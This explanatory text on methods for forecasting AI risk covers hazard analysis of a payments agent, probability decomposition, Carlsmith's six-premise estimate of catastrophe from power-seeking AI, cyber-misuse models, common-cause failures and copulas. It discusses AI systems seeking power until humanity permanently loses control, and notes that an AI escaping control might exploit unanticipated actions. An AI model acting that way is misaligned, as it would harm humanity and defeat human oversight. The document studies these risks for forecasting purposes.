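| How the order to hold could be unsafe | What might happen |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A dangerous payment goes through |
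| It applies to a genuine payment | The agent learns only that the payment hasn't arrived, and sends it again |
| It comes too late | The money has already left, but the bank's records show that the check stopped it |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A firm can't pay its staff, or the payment goes out before anyone has looked at it |

Resending genuine payments could cause a disaster. Suppose the network that carries payments between banks slows down one morning, and the checks hold thousands of genuine payments because their timing looks unusual. The agent follows its instructions to resend any payment that doesn't arrive, and the new payments go through once the network recovers. The person on duty then looks at the original payments, correctly finds nothing wrong, and releases them. Thousands of firms have now been paid twice. Many banks use the same agent, so this happens at all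 of them on the same day, and some run short of cash.

This scenario happened because nobody told the agent the payments were on hold. Every payment was genuine, so the checks had no error to catch. Better checks would not have prevented the failure, nor would running the three checks on different AI models. The banks could tell the agent when payments are on hold, or give each payment a number that the network accepts only once.

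STPA doesn't give a probability for this scenario. If such a slowdown happened once in twenty years and led to double payments one time in five, it would add 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 failures a year, which equals the original estimate for errors that pass all three checks.

The other procedures might have missed this scenario. An inventory of the agent's abilities would include resending payments, but probably not what the person on duty does afterwards. A storyteller could have invented the scenario, but would first have to wonder what the agent knows about a payment on hold. STPA has gaps too, and is unlikely to reveal a thief whom the analyst has left off the diagram. Rismani and colleagues also admit that describing every relationship as control and feedback makes it hard to represent people who decide things together or influence one another socially. A slow loss of human influence over institutions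 would therefore be difficult to draw.

### When to stop

Nobody can list every scenario, so an analyst needs a way to decide when to stop. Carpenter and colleagues recommend another round of speculation as long as its benefits are worth at least the resources it takes. They count three benefits: a more accurate estimate, new ways to prevent harm, and the value of keeping options open.

Suppose a round costs $300,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a failure with an expected loss of $20 million a year. If a cheap safeguard would prevent half of that loss, the expected saving is 0.1 × $20 million × 0.5 = $1 million a year, so the round is worthwhile. If the chance is only one in a hundred, the expected saving is $100,000 a year and the round takes three years to pay for itself.

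This rule is sensible but hard to use, because it requires guessing the chance of discovering a scenario that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the value of continuing depends heavily on this guess. They expect each round to be less useful than the last if a story about one danger also teaches people about similar ones. But new AI capabilities may create dangers as fast as people can write about them, in which case it might be best never to stop.

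Comparing the lists of separate teams gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, should each carry out the analysis and check their lists against one another. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of animals in a population, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to scenarios, the formula is

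total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both.

If one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different scenarios between them, so about five are missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently. If both ask the same language model for ideas, their lists might share 14 scenarios instead of 10. The estimated total would then be about 21, the same number the teams had found between them, so the list would look complete when it wasn't. Obvious scenarios have a similar effect, because both teams are likely to think of them. The formula also counts all scenarios equally, although a single missing one could account for most of the risk. It is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete.

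Long lists have other risks. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have been through many rounds may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have not imagined. Criminals could learn from published stories, and an AI system trying to escape human control might choose actions that people had not prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories private.

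### Evidence that longer lists improve forecasts

Most of the evidence for these procedures concerns the scenarios they produce, and little of it concerns the accuracy of the forecasts. Carpenter and colleagues say that the best way to find out whether speculation is useful is to try it. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, one person carried out all three analyses and co-authors reviewed them. The team then checked the hazards against published research and specialists' opinions. These checks help show that the hazards are realistic, but not that knowing about them would improve anyone's probability estimates.

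Touzet and colleagues say that risk modelling is part of the reason nuclear power and aviation have become much safer. They may well be right, but those industries also introduced better equipment, training and regulation, so their safety record doesn't show how much listing hazards contributed. And if people fix the dangers they find, an industry can become safer without its forecasts becoming more accurate.

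The most relevant evidence comes from the experiments in which researchers removed branches from a diagram. These experiments suggest that people give more weight to causes they can see, so a longer list of scenarios will probably raise people's estimates whether or not those estimates were too low. Suppose a procedure finds one real danger, with a true rate of 0.02 failures a year, and fifty scenarios that could never happen. If forecasters cautiously give each of the fifty a rate of 0.01 a year, they add half a failure a year to the total, which is 25 times the rate of the real danger.

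## Splitting a scenario into steps and giving each a probability

Once analysts have a list of scenarios, they usually estimate how likely each one is by splitting it into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. These probabilities depend on how much detail people see and where the analyst divides the scenario. Detail can make an improbable scenario seem likely, but splitting a scenario into many steps can push the estimate close to zero even when the scenario is likely.

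### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, because whenever both happen, each of them happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and show that people often break it. They argue that a combination of events can match people's idea of how things happen better than one of the events does alone.

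In one experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion of Poland is only one of many possible reasons for a suspension. Each group saw only one statement, so the first group can't have taken its statement to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

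The second group may have answered sensibly, since a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate after the question mentioned a plausible cause of a suspension. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they had failed to imagine a cause, much like the students who saw a shortened diagram of car faults. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers can't both be right, but not which was closer to the truth.

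To catch this error, an analyst can ask the same person how likely the detailed story and the broader event each are, and question any answer that rates the story as more likely. Asking about frequencies also helps. Tversky and Kahneman found that people broke the rule much less often when they thought about how many cases out of a total would fit each description. For the payments agent, an analyst might ask, "If 1,000 banks used this agent for a year, how many would have a serious failure, and how many of those failures would start with stolen credentials?"

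### Lists that raise or lower the total

Another kind of detail comes from listing the ways in which an event could happen. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" describe the same event, but people give the second description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H compared with an alternative A is

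judged P(H) = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A).

For example, a reviewer of the payments agent might assign a support of 1 to "a serious failure this year" and 9 to "no serious failure", which gives a judged probability of 10 percent. If a colleague then splits the failure into stolen credentials, missed errors and double payments, its support might rise to 2 and the judged probability to 2/11, or 18 percent. If the colleague instead lists all the ways a bank could stop or reverse a bad payment, the support for "no serious failure" might rise to 19, and the judged probability would fall to 5 percent. Both lists change the estimate, even though neither contains new evidence about the agent. A safety team that lists only failures will probably get higher estimates than a sales team that lists only safeguards.

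People might give a cause more weight because they assume the researcher had a reason to mention it. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent, even though nobody could mistake the digit for a hint.

The parts can also add up to too little. According to support theory, people's probabilities for two possibilities that cover everything that can happen should add up to exactly 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* in which these probabilities added up to more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others. An analyst therefore can't correct for the effect with a standard discount. It is safer to get an estimate of the whole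 as well as the parts and ask the forecaster to explain any gap. Asking for frequencies should again make the gap smaller, since *Support Theory* reports that the excess is larger for probabilities than for frequencies.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to split an AI catastrophe into steps is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether a certain kind of AI system would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the argument into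 premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
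| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate for the fourth premise, that an AI failure will do a trillion dollars of damage, depends on the earlier premises. He expected smaller failures to give warning first, so the fourth premise requires people to have responded badly to those warnings, which makes it less likely. But if the second and third premises are true, developers are probably building unsafe systems that are tempting to use, and the less responsible developers will use them. He gave the fourth premise a probability of 65 percent.

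Carlsmith rounded the total to 5 percent and warned readers not to take it too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. A less than twofold difference in the probability of each step is enough to produce that range. Six steps multiply to about 1 percent if each has a probability of 46 percent, and to about 40 percent if each has 86 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

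In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Small increases in the individual probabilities are enough to double the original estimate. If each of the first five rises by about 15 percent of its value (from 40 to 46 percent, for example, or from 65 to 75 percent), the product rises from 5.1 to 10.3 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from AI, argue that estimates built this way tend to be too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Their objection combines several complaints, which apply to some estimates more than others.

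One complaint is that some of the steps may not be necessary. Multiplying gives the probability that every step happens, which understates the probability of the harm if it could also happen without one of them. Carlsmith accepts this. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He therefore describes his figure as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to take power.

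This complaint applies to some of his premises more than others. If AI systems take power from nearly all of humanity, they will almost certainly have done a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth premise excludes very few scenarios. The second and third make the catastrophe more likely but aren't strictly necessary. A critic who thinks the estimate is much too low for this reason has to describe catastrophes in which at least one of those two premises is false and argue that they are likely.

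A more serious complaint is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Consider a forecaster who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI companies are careful and a 20 percent chance that they are careless. Three things have to go wrong, and each has a probability of 0.1 if the companies are careful and 0.6 if they are careless. The probability of the first is

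0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2.

After the first failure, the companies are more likely than not to be careless, so the probability of the second failure is 0.4. After two failures, they are almost certainly careless, and the probability of the third is 0.55. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.044. A forecaster who used 0.2 for each failure would get 0.008, less than a fifth of the right answer.

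This adjustment is hard to make. Someone who doubted the first three premises has to imagine a world in which all three turned out to be true. In that world, people who had expected them to be true have a better record, so their views about the fourth premise deserve more weight. But it is hard to reason as those people would without understanding why they were right.

The last complaint is that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. If a harm has a probability of 0.9 and an analyst splits it into 24 necessary steps, the steps must have an average probability of about 0.996. A forecaster who thinks 0.95 already sounds very confident, and gives it to every step, gets 0.95²⁴, or 0.29. With enough steps, an analyst can make almost anything look improbable without giving any step a low probability.

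Forecasters who avoid probabilities near 0 or 1 will underestimate a chain of likely steps, but the same reluctance can make their estimates of rare failures too high. If three steps each have a true probability of 0.01 and a forecaster gives each one 0.05, the product is 125 times too large.

### Replies to the objection

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid for any number of steps, however closely related, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. This is the chain rule. The objection is to the numbers people put into it, and to using it for harms that don't need every step. Carlsmith also points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many.

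An argument built from "or" can err in the opposite direction. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1 percent, the probability of at least one is about 10 percent. A forecaster who gives each route 5 percent, because they are unwilling to go lower, will get 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. People seldom write out this calculation. They more often say that things can go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to feel that the total must be high, which makes the exaggeration harder to spot.

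Critics sometimes add that estimates with many stages have usually turned out too low, but there seems to be no good collection of past forecasts that would show this. One commenter argued that a six-stage estimate is almost certainly too low because the forecaster would have to avoid an underestimate at every stage. The commenter put the chances of doing so at 90, 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent, which multiply to 8 percent. This may have been a joke, but the argument also depends on multiplying probabilities across stages, which is the method being criticized.

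A better test is to divide the same scenario differently. Carlsmith did this himself, using three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also reworded the premises to describe avoiding the catastrophe, and got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. The agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to make all his answers consistent, and he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. Giving each version to a separate group of forecasters who had never seen the others would be more informative.

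### What Carlsmith's reviewers agreed and disagreed about

Several people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for the six steps. A later analysis compared their estimates and found a positive correlation for 13 of the 15 pairs of steps, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one step tended to give a higher probability to the other. If each correlation had independently been equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would have been positive about four times in a thousand.

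That calculation exaggerates the evidence, as the person who made it acknowledged, because all 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers. The analysis left out one reviewer and used guesses for some of the figures for another, Soares. He gave 95 percent for the second and third steps together and 95 percent for the last three together, and the analysis divided each figure equally among its steps. One reviewer with very high numbers for five steps could account for much of the pattern.

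If the pattern is real, it suggests that a reviewer's general outlook affects several of their answers. Someone who thinks strong incentives usually outweigh caution might give a high probability both to companies wanting to build these systems and to companies using them unsafely. Someone who expects sudden leaps in AI ability might give high probabilities to the third and fifth steps.

Reviewers' estimates for different steps can be correlated simply because some reviewers are more pessimistic than others, even if the events aren't linked. If some weather forecasters tend to give higher chances of rain than others, their estimates for Paris on Monday and Tokyo on Tuesday will be correlated, though the weather in the two cities may not be. The correlation also doesn't show that any reviewer set the conditional probabilities too low. Each of Carlsmith's steps already assumes that the earlier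 ones have happened, so a reviewer could account correctly for every link between them and still be more pessimistic than a colleague at each step.

The pattern does affect how an analyst should combine the answers. If one reviewer gives each of three steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives each step 0.8, averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first gives totals of 0.008 and 0.512, and their average is 0.26, more than twice as high.

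### A six-step method tried on cyberattacks

Carlsmith chose his own steps and estimated them himself. Murray and colleagues set out rules for choosing the steps and get the numbers from several experts. Their method is as follows:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Break the probability of success into smaller steps.
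3. Estimate all of these for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past records where possible.
4. Choose measures of what AI systems can do. So far these have been benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

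Murray and colleagues address some of the complaints about multiple stages in their second step. An analyst keeps splitting an event until an expert could reasonably estimate each part, leaving out any part that helps the attacker but isn't necessary. The analyst also avoids including the same cause of failure in two steps. If there is a good record of how often a larger step succeeds, the analyst uses it instead of splitting the step further. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for stopping early. Experts can allow for methods the analyst hasn't listed when they are asked about a broad step. If the steps are narrow, each expert may imagine a different method, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

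They also distinguish an "or" that lets an attacker try several methods from one where choosing a method rules out the others, for example because a second attempt would risk detection. If two independent methods each work 30 percent of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one who must choose.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' actions into 14 types, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. They asked experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, but didn't mention the steps before that. Multiplying these estimates gives the right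 probability for the whole attack if a step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have. Otherwise, the experts may also need to know about the earlier steps. The researchers acknowledge that their steps don't always follow the order of the attack.

### From a best guess to a range

For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers turned each probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used a related curve called PERT, whose average is

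(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6,

where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is the most likely value. If the most likely number of attackers is 100 but the curve runs from 50 to 600, the average is 175. This is why the researchers don't just multiply the best guesses, which can be far below the average when the range is lopsided.

The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of the damage. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the calculation reflects that. Averaging the experts' answers at each step first would instead produce a set of estimates that no expert gave.

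Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on a single scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files, steal its data and demand a ransom. They had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

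### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher if attackers had AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 than if they had no useful AI, and higher still if the AI could do all the tasks in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found that the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI than for those without it. In the example above, if the range around 100 attackers shrank from 50–600 to 80–120, the average would fall from 175 to 100 without any change in the best guess. At least part of the apparent reduction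 in damage could therefore come from the shape of the language model's ranges.

The experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and they agreed more closely on the probabilities of the steps than on the total risk. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, its figures were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. If three quantities were all 70 percent too low, their product would be 97 percent too low. The experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large, and comparing only the probabilities of the steps would have missed most of this gap.

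To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, after replacing three of them and their explanations with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and deliberate errors. It provides little evidence that the other nine probabilities were right, especially since a reviewer who starts from someone else's figures may stay close to them. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the cyber models' exact results.

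### A checklist for judging a decomposition

These questions apply to any estimate built from steps, whether it concerns a payments agent or the end of human control.

- **Could the harm happen without this step?** If so, remove the step or add the route that avoids it. For the payments agent, "the first check misses the error" is necessary for an error to get through but not for a theft that bypasses the checks.
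- **What would the forecaster believe if the earlier steps had happened?** Ask for a sentence explaining why each one happened before asking for the next probability. If the second check has just missed an obvious error, the explanation may also apply to the third.
- **Is there a record for several steps together?** A bank that knows how many bad payments got past all three checks last year should use that number before asking anyone to estimate the checks separately.
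- **Does the answer change when the analyst divides the scenario differently?** Give one group three steps and another group six. A large difference means that the format is affecting the result.
- **Can the routes overlap, and can someone try more than one?** Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes counts some failures twice, and treating a choice between routes as several attempts makes success look too likely.
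- **Has the same person estimated the broad event directly?** That estimate should be at least as high as the estimate for any one scenario that leads to it.
- **What happens if every step is wrong in the same direction?** Changing one step at a time makes the total look more certain than it is.
- **Did the analyst multiply each person's numbers before averaging across people?** If not, ask for the individual totals, which may differ far more than the estimates for any single step.

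## Allowing for failures that share a cause

If an expert estimates the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, multiplying those probabilities already allows for shared causes. But few people can say how often a third check will miss an error that two others have missed, especially if nobody has tested the checks together. Engineers therefore often put the shared cause into the calculation separately. Some of their methods come from nuclear power, where the treatment of shared causes became part of a public dispute in the 1970s.

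### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1953 a statistician at Hanford, where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for US nuclear weapons, proposed estimating the chance of a disaster by studying each event in the chain leading to it and combining the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company decided within eight months that it couldn't get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, and the statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

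The Reactor Safety Study, begun in 1972, got much further. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, led a team of more than 50 people. They combined fault trees with event trees, diagrams that show what follows from an initial fault as each safeguard works or fails.

The team knew that parts could fail together. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on "common mode failures" and techniques for bounding them, which means setting limits on a probability that nobody can estimate directly. For the payments agent, the simplest limits are the two figures already calculated, 0.01 failures a year if the checks are independent and one a year if they always miss the same errors. The true figure probably lies in between, but a hundredfold range is too wide for many decisions.

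In 1977 the NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the fault trees and event trees but found the treatment of common causes inadequate. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes, which can damage several safety systems at once, added almost nothing to the risk. They were certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much.

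Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the probability of a reactor core melting, because it had errors in both directions. Its estimate was pushed up by regulators' cautious assumptions, and it didn't account for operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables serving several safety systems, and the operators found other ways to keep the reactor cool. A later report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, compared their findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute. It argued that the study's figures were too low by less than a factor of four at worst, and were most likely too high.

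The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. According to the NRC's own short history, the summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations could support. A forecaster who handles common causes badly may therefore still reach a reasonable central estimate if other errors offset the mistake, but will probably be too confident in it.

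### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers began using a simple model in the 1970s that gives a figure between the two limits. It divides each component's failures into those that affect all the components at once and those that affect it alone. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the shared fraction. If each of three checks misses an error with probability q, then

P(all three miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

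The first term is the probability of a shared miss, and the second is the probability that the three checks miss the error separately. The formula ignores a tiny overlap between the two. Suppose each check misses one error in ten, as before, and a tenth of those misses are shared. The probability that an error gets past all three is then 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107, instead of 0.001. With ten errors a year, the expected number of failures is about 0.107 a year instead of 0.01.

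| Share of misses common to all three checks (β) | Failures a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 years |
| 1% | 0.020 | 51 years |
| 10% | 0.107 | 9 years |
| 50% | 0.501 | 2 years |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1 year |

Each check misses one error in ten in every row, yet even a shared fraction of 1 percent doubles the failure rate.

The shared fraction also affects which remedies work. When β is 10 percent, shared misses cause more than nine-tenths of the failures. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would reduce the failure rate only from 0.107 to 0.101 a year, while adding an independent one with the same miss rate would reduce it to 0.011. Halving the miss rate of all three existing checks would roughly halve failures, but would cut them to an eighth if the checks were independent.

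The model needs only one extra number from experts, β, and a bank could measure it. If the bank planted 1,000 errors in test payments, each check would miss about 100. All three would miss the same error about once if they were independent, and about 11 times if β were 10 percent. A test with 100 errors would be too small, because all three checks would miss only about one of them even if β were 10 percent. Somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so the test may understate how often the checks miss the same errors.

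The model is inaccurate when only some of the components share a weakness. If two checks run on the same AI model and the third is a person who errs independently, the failure rate is 10 × (0.01 + 0.09²) × 0.1, or 0.018 a year. Assuming all three share the weakness would make the estimate about six times too high. Engineers have versions of the model with extra parameters for failures that affect only some components, but these versions need more data.

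### A hidden common factor

Another approach is to assume that some condition nobody observes directly changes all the miss rates together, and that the checks are independent once that condition is fixed. The careful and careless companies in the previous section were an example. For the payments agent, the hidden factor might be how unfamiliar an error is. Say that nine errors in ten look familiar and each check misses 5 percent of them, while one in ten looks unfamiliar and each check misses 55 percent. Each check still misses a tenth of all errors, but the probability that all three miss is

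0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.0168,

which gives a failure about once in six years. The three checks could run on models from three different companies and still fail together this often, because what they share is the difficulty of the errors.

Experts must estimate how common each condition is and how well each check works under it. This is usually easier than estimating a correlation, because they can picture an unfamiliar error and think about what would happen to it. In longer-range forecasts, the condition can be the pace of AI progress, and experts give separate estimates for fast and slow progress.

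Many different hidden factors could give each check the same individual record. If 1 percent of errors fool every check, and each check independently misses about 9 percent of the rest, each one still misses a tenth overall, but the failure rate is 0.107 a year instead of the original example's 0.168. If a tenth of errors fool every check and the checks catch everything else, the rate is one a year. Testing two checks together would help to tell these cases apart. In the original example, the second check would miss about 33 percent of the errors that got past the first. It would miss 18 percent of them if 1 percent of errors fool every check, and all of them in the case where a tenth do.

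### Bayesian networks

An analyst can include several causes by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The hidden factor and the three checks above form a small network, with an arrow from "unfamiliar error" to each check.

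Forecasters can use the same diagram to reason from effects back to causes. Before any check has looked at an error, the probability that the error is unfamiliar is 10 percent. If one check misses it, the probability rises to 55 percent, and if two checks miss it, the probability rises to 93 percent. The third check will therefore miss about half of the errors that reach it, although it misses only a tenth of errors in general.

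Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to decide when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably risky. They start with a verbal threshold, roughly that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and break it into measurable parts. Their example is phishing, messages that trick people into giving away information or access. One node represents the increase in phishing caused by AI. It has four possible levels and may depend on how easily criminals can get AI tools and how well current methods detect phishing. A final node could give the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

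The numbers would come from tests of AI models, reports of attacks, and experts. An analyst can combine them by treating an expert's opinion as a small set of data. If an expert thinks a check misses 10 percent of errors, and the analyst gives that opinion the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 2 misses in 20. If the check then misses 20 of 100 test errors, the new estimate is (2 + 20) ÷ (20 + 100), or about 18 percent. A more confident expert would get a larger weight, and the tests would change the estimate less, so overconfidence distorts the estimate more than it would in a simple average.

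Jackson and colleagues argue that the method suits rare disasters because it doesn't need a history of them. They point to networks for ship collisions and for chemical plants where a small failure in one unit spreads to others. They say Monte Carlo simulation, by contrast, typically requires historical data. This contrast seems overstated, since Murray and colleagues ran their simulation largely on expert estimates. A better argument for networks is that the diagram shows exactly which links the analyst has included, so readers can object to a particular one.

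The tables can quickly become too large for experts to fill in. If three nodes with four levels each pointed to the phishing node, experts would have to consider 4³ = 64 combinations and give three probabilities for each (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), or 192 in all. Analysts often simplify by allowing each node only success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Ordinary networks also can't contain loops, such as when better detection makes criminals change their methods, which makes defenders change theirs. To show this, an analyst has to extend the network, for example by repeating the nodes for each period.

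Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows are a strong assumption that can be hard to validate. Leaving out an arrow assumes that two quantities are related only through other nodes, and the diagram may still look complete. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether specialists find the network credible, whether its results agree with tests in which experts attack a system, and whether it would have predicted later incidents. The last check would be the most convincing, but it will be slow for rare failures.

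### Copulas and joint extremes

Networks work well for events and for quantities with a few levels. For quantities that vary continuously, such as losses or delays, analysts often use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. The analyst first describes each quantity alone and converts its values into percentiles, so that a loss at the 99th percentile is one that only 1 percent of years exceed. The copula then gives the probability of each combination of percentiles. For two quantities,

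P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where F and G are the separate distributions and C is the copula. A mathematical result called Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution can be written like this.

Experts have to describe each quantity and say how closely the two are related, and someone has to choose the type of copula. That choice can matter more than the correlation. Suppose a bank models its yearly losses from payment errors and from fraud with either of two common types, the Gaussian copula or the t copula. Both have a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom, a setting that makes joint extremes fairly common. Under either one, if we pick two years at random, there is a two-thirds chance that the year with the larger error losses also has the larger fraud losses. But both losses are extreme in the same year more often under the t copula.

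| Both losses exceed a level that each exceeds | If independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year in 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in about 780 years | Once in about 350 years |
| One year in 1,000 | Once in 1,000,000 years | Once in about 18,000 years | Once in about 3,800 years |

At the more extreme level, the chance that one loss is extreme if the other is differs almost fivefold between the two copulas. With the Gaussian copula, this chance falls from 13 to 5 percent between the two rows and approaches zero at still higher levels. With the t copula, it falls from 29 to 26 percent and levels off at about 25 percent. The t copula behaves as if some years were turbulent for both kinds of loss, and this shared turbulence is another hidden common factor.

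Thirty ordinary years of data would do little to show which copula is right, because the two differ mainly in extreme years, which the data wouldn't include. Asking experts for a correlation doesn't help either, since both copulas have the same one. It is better to ask about the extremes directly, though the answer will still be a guess: "If losses from errors were the worst in a century, how likely is it that losses from fraud would be too?"

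### A simulated warehouse

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, used a Gaussian copula to simulate a delivery business with three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods from a warehouse and delivering them). Perrier compared versions with no AI, with AI only for picking, and with AI at every stage. The AI stages usually did better than the non-AI stages they replaced, but had a small chance (about 2 percent for forecasting and picking) of drawing their result from a different distribution meant to represent rare failures.

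He also ran the comparison with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving into each state depends on the current state. A stage's state might be normal operation, minor failure or major failure. The results below are in arbitrary units of cost or time, and the two methods use different scales.

| Method | Stages using AI | Average | Level exceeded 5% of the time | Average of the worst 5% |
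|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Picking | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | All three | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Picking | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | All three | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula version, using AI throughout cut the chance of a total above 30 from 17 to 5 percent, but the worst 5 percent of results were on average 25 percent worse than without AI. A manager who looked only at how often results were bad would miss this danger. In the Markov version, AI made both the average and the bad results worse.

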